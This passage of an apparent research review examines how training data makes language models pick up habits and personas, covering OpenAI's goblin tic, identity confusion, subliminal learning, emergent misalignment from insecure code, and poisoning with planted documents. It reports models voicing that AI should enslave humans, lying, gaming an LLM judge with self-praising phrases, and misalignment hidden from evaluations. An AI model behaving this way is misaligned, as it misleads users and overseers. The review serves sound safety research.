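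DPO avoids this limit because another model can supply the text or researchers can plant it, as Bhalla and colleagues did with goblins. But if the preferred answers contain the name Elara because the model that wrote them overuses it, that model's habit still needs an explanation.

Selection is therefore most plausible as a second step. SFT might copy a 6% share accurately, and selection could then raise its odds tenfold, which would bring the share to 39%. The share would have grown by a factor of 6.5, with none of the growth coming from SFT. Selection could also explain why a moderately common pattern in the examples becomes the default while more common ones don't.

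This can happen even if the reward model scores all names equally. If it gives high scores to gentle fantasy stories, and SFT has made Elara common in those stories, the name will become more common as they do. Researchers could test whether the name itself affects the scores for Olmo 3, because the model that judged its open-ended answers, Qwen3 32B, is openly available. They would change only the heroine's name in a large set of stories and have Qwen score every version. If the scores didn't change, any increase in Elara's use that this judge caused would have to come from its scoring of the rest of the story.

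## Whether a default spreads to other contexts and later models

A reward that favours a word in one kind of answer may make it more common in others, and developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote. A default can therefore persist at about the same rate in the next model, grow more frequent, or transfer to contexts and models in which nobody trained it. People call all three "spreading", but the evidence for each is different.

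### The goblins in ChatGPT

The most detailed account from a commercial developer is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), about ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though nobody found this very alarming. The company hasn't published the underlying rates, so "goblin" may still have been rare after the increase.

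A larger increase came with GPT-5.4 and prompted another analysis. ChatGPT users could then choose a personality, each with its own system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt instructed the model to be a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Still, a third of the mentions appeared in conversations with users who had not chosen Nerdy.

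OpenAI then compared answers from its RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the reward, the figure should be around 50%. The company doesn't report how much higher the scores were, which affects how strongly training pushes the model toward those words.

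The reward explained the mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but it didn't apply without that prompt. Staff tracked the two words during training and found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with it. They also found many examples containing the words in the SFT data for the next model, GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were verbal tics as well, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

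OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex, its coding tool, not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo, this instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

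### Which parts of the loop OpenAI measured

OpenAI attributes the tic's growth across models to a feedback loop. A reward for playfulness favours some answers that contain the tic, so the tic becomes more common in the model's answers. Some of those answers then become supervised fine-tuning data, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic. The published evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

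| Step | Published evidence | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favours creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of the audited datasets | The size of the advantage |
| The words spread beyond the Nerdy prompt | A similar relative rise with and without the prompt | The rates, and a training run without the reward |
| Model-written answers with the words enter the SFT data | "Many" examples in GPT-5.5's data | Their number, and which model wrote them |
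| These examples make the next model use the words more | GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4 | A version of GPT-5.5 trained without the examples |

The effect of the reused answers is an inference. The increase in GPT-5.5 is consistent with it, but the model started training before anyone had identified the faulty reward, so the same reward may have acted on GPT-5.5 directly. Training the model again without the creature examples would separate the two causes, but it would be expensive, and there is no sign that OpenAI did it.

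It is also unclear whether the remedies worked. OpenAI attributes the fall in mentions for GPT-5.4 to retiring Nerdy, which only removed the setting where the words were most common. Testing the new reward and the filtered data would require a model trained after those changes, and OpenAI does not appear to have published figures for one.

### Whether a habit stays with its prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) imitated the goblin case in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took users' questions from Tülu 3's data and had Qwen3-4B write answers that always mentioned a goblin. For each of 15 system prompts, they used SFT to train a separate copy of each model on these answers, and they tested every copy under the other prompts too.

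How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When Llama was trained with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than the average under the others. Across three training prompts in another part of the study, the rate averaged 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others.

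This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, because the two use different measures. Suppose that training raises the goblin rate from 1% to 10% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. Both rates have grown tenfold, which OpenAI would describe as the same relative increase. Zhao and colleagues subtract one rate from the other, so they would find a gap of 9.9 points and conclude that the habit was confined to the prompt. Their 0.4% is one answer in 250, which would be a large number of answers for a service the size of ChatGPT.

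Training would also produce an equal relative increase if it raised the score of "goblin" by the same amount in every context. Adding 2.3 to the score of an unlikely token makes it about ten times as likely, whether its probability was 1% or 0.01%.

Zhao and colleagues explain differently why some prompts confine a habit. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents without special instructions, which also influences its answers under every other prompt. In their account, training under a prompt that resembles the default changes this persona, so the habit appears under other prompts too. They measured resemblance by averaging the model's internal activity at the end of the input over 10,000 web texts for each prompt and comparing the averages. The further a prompt was from the default before training, the more the habit was confined to that prompt, with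 an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama over four kinds of habit.

In an intervention to test this idea, penalizing changes to the answers that Qwen gave without a system prompt reduced its goblin rate outside the training prompt from 39.4% to 4.5%. Under the training prompt, the rate rose from 56.0% to 61.0%.

Earlier training also affects how far a default spreads. Training the goblin habit without a system prompt made it appear in 46.4% of answers under other prompts. A second round of training, under a specific prompt, raised the rate outside that prompt to 68.0%. Without the first round, the same training produced a rate of 0.4%. If goblins had already entered OpenAI's ordinary SFT data, a reward limited to the Nerdy setting could therefore have had wider effects than it would have had on a model without that earlier training. The comparison is limited because these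 experiments used SFT, while OpenAI's reward acted through RL.

A habit trained on one subject can also spread to others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they did so on others. They converted each rate to a position on the bell curve, a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the rates inside and outside the training subject fell close to a straight line, and roughly the same line fitted models from different families. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening the habit on the training subject too. Flattery spread most, appearing about as often on new subjects as on the training subject. Every training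 example showed the trait, so the results may not apply to a word that appears in only a few percent of examples.

### Training a model repeatedly on its own answers

The goblin loop works only if a habit survives, and preferably grows, each time a new model learns from an old one's answers. Roe and colleagues tested this with seven traits, including superstitious optimism, flattery, misanthropy and a mystical tone they call bliss. They counted a trait as growing if its score rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later. Traits seldom grew under SFT, whether the models learned from answers or from free-form documents.

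Even the cases in which a trait grew under SFT were mostly due to chance. The researchers repeated several of them with new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts when they kept the first model that had learned it, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model too.

Preference training gave a different result. In each cycle, the researchers trained the latest model further with DPO, using its own answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. Bliss grew strongly, in some runs until it reached an extreme. Superstitious optimism grew or held steady in most settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment grew only a little. The judge model rated the answers as fairly coherent throughout, but the sentences became very short in the example the paper follows most closely.

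When the researchers restarted every DPO cycle from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. A simple calculation shows why a restart can matter so much. Suppose a round of preference training doubles the odds of Elara, who starts at 6%. If each round continues from the last, the doublings multiply:

6% → 11% → 20% → 34% → 51% → 67%

If each round starts again from the original model, it doubles the original odds and ends at 11% every time. Real rounds vary in their effect, and a restarted model does learn from preferred answers that show more of the trait than the original model's answers. But one round changes the weights by a limited amount, and a restart discards that change. The one restarted setup in which a trait grew fits this explanation, because its large dataset and a learning rate that never fell could change the model more in each round. Even in that setup, the growth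 stopped after the second cycle.

However, continuing from the same weights isn't enough to make the trait grow. Roe and colleagues found no growth when they repeatedly trained a model on its own documents without restarting it. A model trained to reproduce its own text already matches its target. DPO instead rewards the difference between the better and worse answers, so it keeps strengthening the trait as long as the latest model shows more of it than the model that supplies the worse answers. The trait grew even when the worse answers came from the model of two cycles earlier, which was only slightly different.

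Models can lose variety over generations even when a trait's average stays constant. Suppose each generation of the table that perfectly copies its training frequencies learns from 1,000 stories by the one before. Elara's expected share stays at 6% indefinitely, but some rare names drop out of each sample by chance and can't return. After 20 generations, the expected collision probability rises from 0.013 to 0.033, which reduces the effective number of names from 77 to about 31. Roe and colleagues scored one trait at a time, so their main results wouldn't show this kind of narrowing. The calculation assumes that every training story comes from the previous model, which is more extreme than what developers do.

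### How SFT and reward training could form a loop

In OpenAI's loop, SFT on a model's answers is followed by a reward that favours some of them, whereas Roe and colleagues kept these two kinds of training separate. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports an example of that sequence within a single model. The model first learned by SFT from answers that a teacher had written to satisfy a list of grading criteria, then went through RL with a judge that used such criteria. It increasingly described its own answers as correct, complete or the right length. After 600 steps of RL, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for a model that had started with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token.

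The phrases evidently raised the first model's score. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for mere claims of quality, that model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's barely changed. SFT had introduced this way of talking, and the reward made it far more common.

A rough model of the full loop shows when a tic would grow from one generation to the next. Let the old model use the tic at a low rate p. Its answers make up a share f of the relevant SFT examples for the new model, and the other examples don't contain the tic. If SFT copies faithfully, the new model starts at f × p. If the reward then multiplies the rate by t, the new model ends at

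new rate = f × t × p

The tic grows if the fraction of examples reused (f) times the tilt (t) is greater than 1. With a tenfold tilt, it doubles in every generation if a fifth of the examples are reused, and halves if a twentieth are. Starting from fresh weights does not prevent this growth, because the new model learns the tic from the SFT data. In the restarted DPO experiments of Roe and colleagues, by contrast, nothing taught the new model to reproduce the old one's answers before preference training began. Their results are therefore evidence against growth through SFT alone, but do not rule out OpenAI's explanation.

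### Habits that pass between different models

Developers also train on text written by other companies' models, and this can transfer habits between models that have little else in common. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a response. It was right 97.1% of the time on responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, compared with 20% for random guessing. After the researchers removed the punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, accuracy was still 88.9%, so much of the difference lies in which words a model uses and how often.

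They then fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat, a set of ChatGPT-generated dialogues. The classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. The classifier told these two models apart with 98.9% accuracy. The recognisable style came almost entirely from the SFT data rather than the pretrained model.

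This is strong evidence that defaults transfer from teacher to student, but it doesn't show whether they grow stronger. A classifier can identify the teacher whether the student uses one of its characteristic phrases half as often as the teacher, equally often or ten times as often. The result also doesn't show how far any particular default spreads, because two models could share their openings, layout and typical length and still give their heroines different names.

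Sun and colleagues also left each model out of the classifier's training in turn, then used the classifier to assign that model's responses to one of the others. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT, along with most of Claude's and Gemini's. These models may have learned from ChatGPT's text, directly or through the web, but the same result could occur if ChatGPT simply had the most ordinary style of the models available to the classifier.

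In all these cases the student could learn the habit from visible text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers became fonder of owls too, although the researchers had filtered the data and it never mentioned owls.

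The effect generally required the teacher and the student to start from the same model, and Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. The teacher's trait is a particular change to the original weights, which slightly alters everything the teacher writes, including numbers. Training a student with the same starting weights to match those numbers pushes it towards the same change, so the student also acquires the preference for owls. In a model with different starting weights, the weights that affect the numbers have no such connection to owls.

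Subliminal learning is thus a poor explanation for the lighthouses that appear in stories by four developers' models, which presumably don't share starting weights. It could matter for successive models from one company. If the old and new models began from the same pretrained weights, removing every example with the word "goblin" would not necessarily remove the preference. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 began from the same weights. The SFT experiments of Roe and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. Every generation restarted from the same original model, so any hidden signal could pass from teacher to student along with the visible one, and the traits still rarely grew.

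### What a laboratory would have to publish

OpenAI investigated its models' mentions of goblins because people had noticed them. A habit that faded after one generation would have attracted no attention, so the case is little help in estimating how often such loops occur. To estimate that, a laboratory would need to select phrases in advance, such as several hundred that its current model overuses, and track all of them in the next models, including any that disappear.

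It would have to give each phrase's actual rate per million words on a fixed set of prompts, with and without each special system prompt, after pretraining, SFT, preference training and RL. Percentage increases aren't enough because they don't show the starting rate. It would also have to report how many SFT examples contain the phrase, which model wrote each one, and the average difference in reward between answers with and without the phrase. Researchers could then estimate the share f and the tilt t for hundreds of phrases at once.

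Estimates like these would still be correlations, so the laboratory would need to run a controlled test on a few phrases. It could train small versions of the new model with the reused examples removed, with the reward corrected, with both changes and with neither. Outsiders can't do all of this with Olmo 3, even though its data is open, because other developers' models generated many of its SFT answers. Its data is better suited to studying transfer.

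The first model that OpenAI trained after the goblin investigation would be a good one to examine first. The faulty reward is gone, so t should be close to 1. In that case, the rough model of the loop predicts that the creatures will become rarer with each generation, even if some of the old examples get through the filter.

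## Whether a narrow dataset changes a model's persona, and whether size protects it

Ordinary fine-tuning data can give a model a habit of wording, such as mentioning goblins too often. It can also make a model built by a company other than Anthropic introduce itself as Claude, which seems to be a change in persona, the character the model presents to users. Stated identity is the easiest part of a persona to check, because there is a right answer.

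### Models that name the wrong company

In one early case, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and directed a user to an OpenAI link. iFlytek denied that Spark was a relabelled ChatGPT and blamed training data the two models shared. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found similar confusion in seven. The confused models' outputs differed too much for one to be a copy of another, so the researchers attributed the errors to hallucination. But their test can't rule out training on another model's text, because a model built from scratch and then trained on ChatGPT's answers could also have distinct outputs.

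A much larger survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each and without a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. But with 320 answers per model, even a model that errs 0.3% of the time has a 62% chance of doing so. Only about 8% of all answers were wrong, and the median model was wrong less than 1% of the time.

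The wrong answers follow two patterns. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 name another model, they name Claude at least 95% of the time, which looks like a default. Perceptron Mk1 gives a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but those names span more than a dozen identities, so it seems to have no settled identity.

### Training answers that contain no names

The best evidence that other models' text can cause this comes from a controlled experiment, *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*. The researchers had several teacher models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, answer 1,000 everyday requests from a public dataset. They removed every example that mentioned a model or an AI company, then fine-tuned open models on each teacher's answers. The dataset's original human-written answers served as a control.

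Before fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers to identity questions. Training on the human answers raised this to 45.5%, and training on GPT-4o's answers instead raised it to 70.5%. The model claimed to be Claude in 2.8% of its answers after training on the human answers, and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

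The sentence "I'm Claude" never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model can't have copied it from there. The researchers think the model had already learned in pretraining what Claude's writing looks like and what its author is called. Two other results support this. Pythia, an older model whose pretraining text contains few chatbot transcripts, was the only pretrained model that didn't claim to be GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. And when the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in a crude "caveman" style, the increase in claims to be Claude almost disappeared in two of three models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the increase fell from 66 percentage points to 28, so the content of the answers must also have mattered there.

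This differs from the subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues describe, which generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Here the connection comes from text on the web that both kinds of model generated.

A rough calculation shows how 1,000 ordinary answers could have such an effect. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is Claude, and Claude is 1% more likely than another assistant to write each answer. If the answers are independent evidence about a single author, together they multiply the odds by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and the probability rises above 99%. Fine-tuning doesn't combine evidence this neatly, and the measured rate stopped near 53%. But the calculation shows why a weak signal in every example can matter more than a strong one in a few. Claude's style was present throughout the dataset, whereas 940 of the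 1,000 invented stories are evidence against Elara.

The experiment used one training run per setup and 22 identity questions, so noise could explain its smaller differences but probably not its large ones.

### Rival explanations for a wrong name

None of this shows how Claude's text got into any particular commercial model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, which would fit Kimi's consistent claims. But the accusation concerns capabilities such as coding and doesn't mention identity. Claude models also sometimes claim to be DeepSeek or Qwen when asked in Chinese, and nobody has accused Anthropic of training on those models. Chinese web text that associates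 AI assistants with those names is a simpler explanation.

A leading question can also make a model give the wrong name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, and both answered Claude 2.0. Neither had a system prompt stating its real name.

Later training can hide a model's confusion about its identity without removing the source of that confusion. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked models about their identity indirectly, through stories and puzzles, with up to three follow-up questions. Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong identity in 61% of conversations, and its successor K2.6 did so in 11%. Qwen's rate fell from 74% to 14% between two versions. Krishna and Jain suspect, but did not test, that the developers added identity training. If a model names itself correctly, that is therefore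 weak evidence that it never learned from another model's text.

### Whether the character comes with the name

A model can identify itself as Claude without behaving like Claude. In the experiment with 1,000 answers, a large Qwen model identified itself as Claude 40.3% of the time after training on Claude's text, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But all five of the Claude-trained model's answers about Taiwan called it an inalienable part of China, while Claude described the island's status as contested.

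*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested the effect of telling models in the system prompt that they were Claude. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, then gave uncensored answers to 85% of questions on sensitive Chinese topics, up from 17%. In scenarios that rewarded lying, its rate of lying fell from about two-thirds to 22%. But other assistant identities, including ChatGPT and a plain "helpful assistant", also reduced lying to between 20% and 40%, so most of that drop wasn't specific to Claude.

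Kimi K3 hardly changed under the same instruction. It also rarely used Claude's typical phrases about honesty, although it had introduced itself as Claude in four of ten conversations on July 17. Three days later the researchers got no such claims in 40 attempts, presumably because Moonshot had changed how it serves the model.

An assigned name does affect some behavior. Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o choose "GPT" or "Gemini" for each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Without a system prompt, it had no significant preference. It favored GPT in 94% of its choices when told that it was ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when told that it was Gemini. Names, opinions, style and honesty can evidently change separately, so a wrong name is poor evidence that the rest of the persona has changed.

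### From insecure code to a harmful character

A narrow dataset can also change much more about a model's behavior than the name it gives itself. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they call emergent misalignment and first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks in which every answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model went on to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also told users that AI should enslave humans, gave violent advice and praised Nazi ideology in response to harmless questions unrelated to programming.

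Across eight test questions, 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models such as GPT-3.5. The 20% probably overstates how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

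The control datasets show that the frequency of insecure code can't by itself explain the change. Training on secure code didn't have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The answers in that second control contained the same tokens at the same rates, and only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, because a malicious character would slip a flaw into code for someone who wanted working software.

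Another of their datasets is closer to a case of skewed token frequency. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which filled the data with numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences. The trained model sometimes gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training prompts. Training on sequences that GPT-4o had written without the instruction had almost no effect. The skewed numbers are an obvious possible cause, but GPT-4o was both teacher and student, so subliminal learning could also have contributed.

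In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to search GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. One feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment of the fine-tuned models.

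They propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever ones make the training answers more likely. A malicious character makes insecure code more likely, so strengthening it lowers the loss, but this also brings out the character's views on unrelated subjects, such as who should rule the world. The same reasoning applies to Claude's style. The proposal fits the finding by Betley and colleagues that a pretrained model without any safety training becomes misaligned too. It also fits the finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

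An imbalance in the fine-tuning data should therefore change the model's persona when most of the examples fit the same persona and the model already knows it from pretraining. A heroine's name that appears often doesn't identify any particular kind of author, so it should mostly affect the model's vocabulary.

### How much of the data has to be bad

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in different proportions, in sets of 6,000 examples. Subtly wrong health advice made GPT-4o misaligned when it made up 25% of the examples, while insecure code had a mild effect at 75%. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the model still passed every behavioral test.

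The difference between health and code makes sense if each example counts as evidence about the character. Bad answers are then evidence for a harmful character, and good answers are evidence against one. If both count equally, they balance when 50% of the answers are bad. If a piece of dangerous health advice counts three times as much as a piece of sound advice, they balance at 25%. A programmer can leave a flaw in code by accident, so flawed code should be weaker evidence, and the balance should come at a higher percentage than for health advice.

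Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and noticed moral effects mainly when more than 75% of the finance, health or legal answers were wrong. Mixed code data had no such effect. The paper is unreliable on lower percentages, though, because its results section describes the effects of 10% to 25% wrong answers as insignificant, while its discussion reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned outputs over the same range.

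A clean test result may also be misleading when only a small share of the training data is harmful. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports models that behave badly only in contexts resembling the harmful part of their training data. In models trained on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless and honest answers, misalignment under a system prompt about coding increased with the share of insecure code. A model trained on 20% harmful fish recipes showed misalignment when the researchers gave ordinary questions a marine setting. Mixing in good data can thus confine a bad persona to certain contexts, much as some system prompts confined the goblins, and an evaluation that doesn't include those contexts would miss it.

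### Predicting a change of persona from the data

If fine-tuning strengthens characters that the model already has, it should be possible to measure which of them a dataset favours before training on it. Anthropic's researchers introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain the procedure. They write one prompt that brings out a trait, such as flattery, and one that suppresses it, then collect answers under both. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behavior. At one layer of the network, they average the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtract:

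persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activity as it writes strengthens the trait. To screen a dataset, researchers run its answers through the model and measure how far the resulting activity extends in the vector's direction. If it extends far, training on the data will probably strengthen the trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for traits such as evil from copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saved during pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still worked on the finished model. This is good evidence that fine-tuning selects among existing characters instead of building new ones.

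The vectors are also useful for filtering training data. On several datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, *Concept Influence* (2026) compared such vectors with influence functions, an older method that estimates each example's effect on the trained model. Removing the examples that the vectors flagged reduced flattery in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model more than removing those that influence functions flagged.

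But someone has to choose the traits first. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight vectors to compare two datasets that taught a model the same false facts in different ways. Only the flattery vector separated the two on all seven facts, and the vectors for evil and callousness tended to point the opposite way. According to the paper, the method can't flag a failure nobody has anticipated. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) avoids trait vectors by condensing the whole dataset into one average signature and adding it to the untrained model's activity during a test. This still requires test questions that would reveal the unwanted behavior. Neither method would likely have revealed a preference for lighthouses before someone had noticed it.

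### Larger models are not safer

Most of the evidence suggests that a few thousand odd examples can change even a large model's persona, rather than being learned as an exception. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with between 4 and 671 billion parameters, on the same 5,400 programming examples. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower the insecure copy scored than the secure copy in each of two training runs.

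| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, pretrained only | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B, pretrained only | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

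Including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. For reckless medical advice it was 0.90.

The threshold of around 200 billion parameters that Schreiber and Goldstein infer can't be general, because all 12 models in their own medical experiment became misaligned. Betley and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial and sports advice misaligned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The rate of misalignment was higher in larger models, except in the Gemma family. A model's size seems to determine how weak a hint can be and still change its persona.

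Factors other than size also varied. The models came from four families, and the researchers set the learning rate separately for each one. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 are the same size, yet the effect was about twice as big in the fully trained one. Models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, even after allowing for size.

The length of training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure coding task before its misalignment became detectable. They conclude that overtraining causes the problem and that stopping early prevents it. Betley and colleagues concluded the opposite after following a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose coding skill was still improving after the misalignment had begun. The disagreement may come partly from how they measured misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein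 counted a copy as safe if its score didn't differ significantly from the secure version's, whereas Betley and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of misaligned answers, which can reveal a shift before it affects many answers.

Other habits depend on size in different ways. In the identity experiment, the larger Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 models adopted their teachers' names more readily than the smaller ones, but the smallest version of Tülu 3 picked up accidental habits most consistently. Larger models may be better at recognising a character from faint clues, while smaller ones may rely more on superficial cues such as formatting.

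There is less evidence on whether size protects the variety of a model's answers. Larger models did somewhat better in the tests by Banayeeanzade and colleagues and by Groot and colleagues, but neither study trained models of different sizes on the same skewed dataset to compare how much variety they lost.

### The share of examples or their number

The dose experiments don't show whether the harm depends on the share of bad examples or their number, because the total was always 6,000 examples, so a 25% share always meant 1,500 bad ones. In a dataset of 600,000, those 1,500 would do little harm if the share matters, but as much as before if the number does.

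Research on deliberately planted documents suggests that their number matters more than their share of the training data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of documents needed to teach a model a narrow behavior barely grew between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models had trained on far more text, so the planted documents made up a much smaller share of it.

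This is compatible with shares mattering elsewhere. The planted behavior was tied to a context that ordinary documents didn't contain, so adding more of them never showed the model a different response in that context. Roughly the same was true of the 220 prompts about Tülu 3's maker. Elara's case differs because adding 9,000 stories about other heroines to the 1,000 invented ones would cut her share from 6% to 0.6%.

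The evidence therefore suggests that a pattern's effect depends on its share of the examples that fit the same context, once there are enough of them for the model to learn the pattern at all. For a persona, that context can be very broad. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of sound health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Good answers on one subject evidently reduce misalignment on others, although conditional misalignment shows that they may not do so in every context.

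The same result shows that the order of the training data matters. Those 120 examples worked because they came last. They amounted to 2% of the number of insecure examples and could hardly have outweighed them if both sets had been shuffled into a single dataset.

### The missing scaling experiment

The missing experiment would independently vary model size, the narrow examples' share of the dataset, and their number. It would need a family of models pretrained on the same text in the same order, with perhaps 1, 7, 30 and 200 billion parameters. Each model would train on 60, 600 or 6,000 narrow examples, mixed into datasets of 6,000, 60,000 and 600,000. If the share determines the outcome, 60 examples in 6,000 should have the same effect as 6,000 in 600,000. If the number determines it, 600 examples should have the same effect in all three datasets.

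The added examples would need two versions, one from the same context as the narrow examples and one from unrelated contexts, because only the first should dilute the pattern. The researchers would also have to compare the models at equal loss on the narrow task, so that they didn't mistake a large model's faster learning for greater susceptibility. They should train the models on both a harmless persona and a skewed set of heroines' names, since size may affect the two differently. For example, a large model might reproduce a 6% share for the name Elara more accurately than a small one and also take on a new persona more quickly.

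## Whether deduplication and data mixing remove defaults

If an imbalance in the fine-tuning data causes a default, changing the data should weaken it. Two standard tools for this are deduplication, which removes identical or nearly identical items, and mixing, which combines a narrow dataset with broader text. There is good evidence for both, but most of it concerns word-for-word copying, loss, and benchmark scores. Researchers have rarely counted which answers a model gives when a request leaves the choice open.

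### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

The simplest deduplication method compares whole examples and keeps one copy of each, so it misses a paragraph shared by two otherwise different documents. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) therefore search for shared passages. Their program joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts every position alphabetically by the text that follows. This puts identical passages next to each other, so a single pass finds them. When two documents share at least 50 consecutive tokens, the program deletes the passage from one of them.

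Their second method catches near-duplicates, such as travel advertisements that differ only in the names of the cities. It splits each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and compares the two sets of runs:

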